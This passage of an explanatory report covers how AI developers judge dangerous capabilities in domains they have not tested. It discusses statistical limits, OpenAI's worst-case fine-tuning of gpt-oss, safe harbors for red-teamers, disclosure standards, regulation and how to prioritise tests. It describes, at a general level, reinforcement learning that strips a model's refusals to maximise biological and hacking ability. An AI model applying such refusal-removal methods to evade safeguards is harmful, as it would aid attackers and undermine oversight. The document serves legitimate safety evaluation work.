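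The skill probably came from training on chess rather than from transfer. GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher, according to a December 2023 OpenAI paper that Willison (2024) quotes. This doesn't establish what gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from, but someone at OpenAI had evidently thought about chess and chosen the better games. OpenAI may have known that its models could play, in which case the outsiders corrected only the public's estimate.

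## What can be concluded about danger in an untested domain

The argument's final claim is that a judgment that a model is not dangerous is least reliable in the domains its developer avoided. How true this is depends on the reasons for the judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a safety case as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that justify a system's safety. In a safety case, a developer can argue that the model lacks a harmful ability, that safeguards would stop people from using that ability, or that little harm would follow even if people used it. A missing test mainly undermines the first argument.

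### Three statements about one ability

A developer might write "we found no evidence that the model can do this" after testing the model and finding that it fell short, after inferring its ability from other domains, or without knowing whether it can. The statement would be true in all three cases, so readers learn almost nothing from it about what the model can do.

Suppose a developer has to report whether a new model can steal from smart contracts. It has decided to require identity checks for users if the model can exploit 25% or more of recent flaws, with eight attempts at each. Depending on what the developer knows, the entry should look like one of these:

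| Position | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Tested and fell short | Contract auditors tested a helpful-only version on 60 flaws that became public after its training cutoff. With good tools and eight attempts at each, it exploited 7 (12%, upper limit 21%). A result of 25% or more from another competent tester would overturn this conclusion. |
| Inferred | No test in this domain. General hacking scores suggest about 12%, but the true figure could be as high as 58%. This assumes that the model's skill at contracts is roughly in line with its other hacking skills. |
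| Unknown | No test in this domain and no estimate. Identity checks will apply as if the model were over the limit. |

The 21% in the first entry is the usual one-sided 95% upper limit. A model that could exploit 21% of such flaws would succeed on 7 or fewer out of 60 only about 5% of the time.

The 58% comes from the log-odds scale used earlier for untested domains, on which 12% is −2. If the model's strength in the domain and the difficulty of the tasks are each uncertain by a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The upper limit is then −2 + 1.645 × 1.41 ≈ 0.33, which converts to 58%.

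Both entries have the same best estimate, but only the tested one supports releasing the model without identity checks. The inferred entry leaves about a 26% chance that the model is over the limit. An inference could support the same decision if its whole plausible range were below 25%, which would require a very low estimate or a good reason to think the uncertainty was smaller.

When a model's capability is unknown, a developer can justify releasing it only if they would also release a highly capable model. That holds here if the identity checks work, since the developer is adding them anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI take the same approach to chemical and biological weapons. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on this approach, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

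The fifth step is therefore too broad. It applies only to developers that say a model *cannot* do something in a domain they never tested. A developer that admits it doesn't know, and takes precautions, has made no capability judgment that could be wrong.

### From "unknown" to an upper limit

A first test can be very small. If the model in the example failed on all 11 flaws it was tested on, the developer could put its success rate below 25% with the same confidence. If the model succeeded once, the developer would need to test it on 18 flaws to reach the same conclusion. But the flaws have to be a fair sample of those a thief might attack, and the model has to make a real effort, so the test needs domain experts and a helpful-only version of the model.

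*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of this kind that OpenAI built for biology. Biologists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used that were not available online. They then described the result of getting a step wrong, and the model had to find the mistake. The final set had 52 procedures, and twelve experts answered one question about each to provide a human comparison. Cheng and colleagues call for difficult, realistic hacking tests, also written by people with deep expertise.

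If the first score is near the limit, the tester can add attempts and better tools until the score stops rising. Wallace and colleagues found that whether extra attempts raise the score depends on how the tester uses them. On two biology tests, asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not improve the score. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the share solved at least once kept growing with more attempts, and they estimated that it would reach 75% after 367 tries at each puzzle.

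A score that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds may not level off at a useful point as attempts increase, so the tester has to decide how many attempts an attacker could make. Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts on a private copy of a system, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live one. Anyone can copy a smart contract and attack it in private, so 367 attempts would be a reasonable number to test.

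The most demanding check is to train the model in the domain and see how good it gets. This matters most for models with published weights, since an attacker could do the same.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with published weights since GPT-2. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger of its two versions as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

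The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from school, university and other contests and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

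OpenAI compared the result with its own o3 and with three models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 was meant to show whether gpt-oss came near the level OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both domains. The comparison with the public models was meant to show how much the release would add to what attackers already had.

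In biology, the training made a large difference. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the rough human-expert baseline of 20%. The trained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and trailed it on the other three. On four more tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the trained version was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web search. It was worse than experts at finding errors in procedures.

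In cybersecurity, the training achieved little. The score on professional puzzles rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other techniques added at most four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which training on more hacking puzzles would not necessarily fix.

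Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. They say this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Strictly, such an experiment finds a *lower* limit on what training can achieve. The result can be treated as an upper limit only if nobody who downloads the model will train it much better than OpenAI did. That was a fair assumption in August 2025, since OpenAI used its best training methods, but it becomes weaker as methods improve, because people can apply the new methods to the public weights.

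Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several possible shortcomings. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and some scores were uncertain by several points. They also did not retrain the other public models, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

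The comparison with o3 is reliable only if OpenAI was right in its earlier judgment that o3 was below High. o3 may have been only slightly below that level, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology the month before. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could together reach a dangerous level.

In the same study, Wallace and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems. They inferred that the model was far from High and that a little more training would be unlikely to change that. This was a sensible judgment, and they stated it openly. Chemistry is a less clear case of inference. OpenAI groups it with biology, and the training data included chemistry questions, but all eight tests in that category were biological.

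A developer would need practice tasks to repeat the experiment in a domain it had avoided, and it has none of its own. It could use the published benchmarks for smart contracts, but it would have to commission chemical weapons tasks from specialists. That would be slow, and the collected tasks would themselves be hazardous.

### Who is allowed to test

Outsiders can test a domain that a developer won't, but the developer's terms of service may forbid it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into the most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also end a researcher's other work if it depends on the same account.

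Longpre and colleagues also report that researchers respond by choosing safer subjects, such as text instead of more provocative images. If that is common, outsiders will avoid many of the same domains as developers, for a related reason. But the evidence is thin because it comes from informal conversations among the paper's many co-authors and their colleagues.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow a company's rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to take legal action against them. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, the company could let universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

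In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) added proposals for standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected company.

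In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a firm that connects companies with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing that companies can adopt. CyberScoop compares it with the US Justice Department's decision, four years earlier, to stop seeking criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The safe harbor fills a gap, since AI safety research often involves no hacking in the usual sense. But it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and no company can excuse someone from a criminal offence such as creating illegal images.

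Evaluators whom a developer invites can have legal protection written into their contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this would reduce the temptation to narrow a test or soften its conclusions for fear of legal trouble, though the contracts would take longer and cost more to negotiate. The protection would cover only work within the agreed scope, so an evaluator who looks into an embarrassing domain that the developer left out would again face legal risk. The list of domains in the contract may therefore matter more than the protection itself.

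Verified access, in which a company gives approved users more freedom than the public, has a similar limit. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets defenders use its models for security work that it would otherwise block, but has no obvious place for someone who wants to test a model's abilities in chemistry. Anthropic also has a more general programme for outside researchers, but Longpre and colleagues warn that companies may favour applicants they know or agree with.

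Outsiders can also write a test and let the developer run it. Academics did this with ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran it on its own models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public, and gave the academics the results and transcripts to check. A group of chemists or casino mathematicians could offer a developer the same arrangement. They would need no special access, but the developer could decline, and they would have to trust that it had made a serious effort to elicit the model's abilities.

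Government testers depend less on whether a company is willing to test a subject. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation said it would evaluate models before release. Security officials have good reason to test models on chemistry and hacking, but much less reason to test them on gambling.

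Outside access to AI models is improving more slowly than it could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports agreement among academics that deeper access allows closer scrutiny, and that secure facilities can provide that access with limited risk to companies' secrets. It also notes a gap between the facilities that are possible and those that exist.

### What developers disclose

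Readers can tell a tested claim from an inferred one only if the developer explains what it did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts. It asks a developer to state:

- which danger the test concerns, and what score would rule it in or out
- how many questions there were, with an example, and how the developer marked them
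- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards and what elicitation
- the score, its uncertainty and a human comparison
- what the developer concluded, and what result would have proved the conclusion wrong

Under the standard, developers should also report predictions about future models, the time allowed for interpreting results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

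In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (October 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any. All three reports lacked example questions, full details of elicitation and any statement of what would prove their conclusions wrong.

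| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies published these reports before the standard existed, so the scores show what information readers lacked, not whether the companies broke promises. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports partly because they were unusually detailed, and other developers' reports were probably worse. Some of the scoring was subjective, though two people assessed most of the tests, and Reed and colleagues then invited the companies to object.

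A missing detail can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio used the test's harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

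The standard grades only the tests that a developer reports, so a developer that runs no chemistry test loses no marks for it. This gap matters more for avoided domains. Of the benchmarks that Reed and colleagues graded, only one was labelled as covering chemistry, and it was in Google DeepMind's report. A short list of the domains a developer did not test, with a reason for each, would show readers where they were relying on inference or on nothing.

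### What the rules require

Current rules list a few dangers and leave the rest to developers' judgment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is binding and relies mainly on disclosure. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement with six companies.

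| Rule | Dangers it names | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Evaluate the model for these risks, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
| SB 53 | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
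| White House accord | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | Set up internal controls and have an outside auditor check them |

All three mention chemical weapons, so a large developer can no longer treat chemistry as outside its responsibility. But the European code lists the four kinds of weapon as a single risk, so it is unclear how much separate testing chemistry needs. The accord's list, as reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), doesn't name nuclear weapons, though the list is not exhaustive.

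None of the rules names gambling or smart contracts. Developers could count theft from smart contracts as a cyberattack, but the thresholds are high. SB 53 covers financial losses only above $1 billion from a single incident, and the Balancer theft of $120 million was about an eighth of that. The law also excludes thefts in which the thief personally directs the model, because the model is then under human oversight. Under the European code, developers must also look for other large-scale risks. That might lead a developer to consider smart contracts, but the decision is left to the developer.

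The accord's auditors may not fill the gap either. The companies agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. More importantly, their job under the accord is to assess whether a company's controls work. An auditor could find that all of a company's controls work even if the company has none for smart contracts because nobody there thought it needed one.

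### Choosing what to test first

Nobody can test every domain, because there are thousands of them and experts' time is scarce, so a longer list of compulsory domains would not solve the problem. Developers need a way to choose that doesn't depend on which subjects they find respectable. A simple rule is to estimate how much harm a different decision could prevent, multiply it by the chance that a small test would change the decision, and divide by the cost of the test.

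The table applies this rule to four possible tests. All the figures are invented except the 26%, which comes from the inferred entry in the worked example.

| Test | Harm it could help prevent | Chance it changes the decision | Cost | Expected benefit per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First smart-contract test | £100 million | 26% | £50,000 | £520 |
| First chemistry test | £5 billion | 5% | £1 million | £250 |
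| Sixth virology test | £20 billion | 0.1% | £500,000 | £40 |
| First casino-mathematics test | £1 million | 1% | £20,000 | £0.50 |

Virology involves the greatest harm but comes third because, after five earlier tests, a sixth would change little. The smart-contract test comes first because it is cheap and the developer's plausible range extends well above and below its 25% limit. Wide uncertainty matters only when the range includes values on both sides of the limit. If the whole range were above it, the developer could add identity checks without testing.

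Another objection is that a published test can help attackers, who might find hazardous information in its questions or use it to train a model. The rule can include the expected harm from a leak in the test's cost. If the chemistry test had a 1% chance of leaking and causing £1 billion of harm, its cost would rise from £1 million to £11 million and its benefit would fall to about £23 per £1 of cost. It would then rank below the sixth virology test, assuming the virology test posed no such risk.

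The developer could keep the questions secret and publish only the conclusion, with a statement from an independent body that had seen the rest. If that reduced the chance of a leak to 0.1% and cost another £500,000, the benefit would recover to £100 per £1. Wallace and colleagues made a similar choice when they described their training of gpt-oss in general terms and did not release the dangerous versions. The risk of a leak is therefore usually a reason to test privately rather than skip the test.

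A developer can also reasonably postpone testing a domain where little harm is possible. In the table, the casino test isn't worth its cost, because the developer would almost certainly release the model whatever the score. The developer should still report the model's ability at casino games as "unknown" rather than imply that it is low. If a betting company later wanted to use the model to find and exploit problem gamblers, the possible harm would be much greater, and the developer would need to test for that use specifically.

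The rule's main weakness is that the developer supplies the estimates, and distaste for a subject could lead it to underestimate the possible harm. Asking outside specialists for the figures would help, although a smart-contract auditor, for example, has a reason to overstate the harm. Publishing the estimates would let both sides argue about them. The developer should also revise them for each new model, since the chance that a test would change the decision can rise from 1% to 20% after one release.
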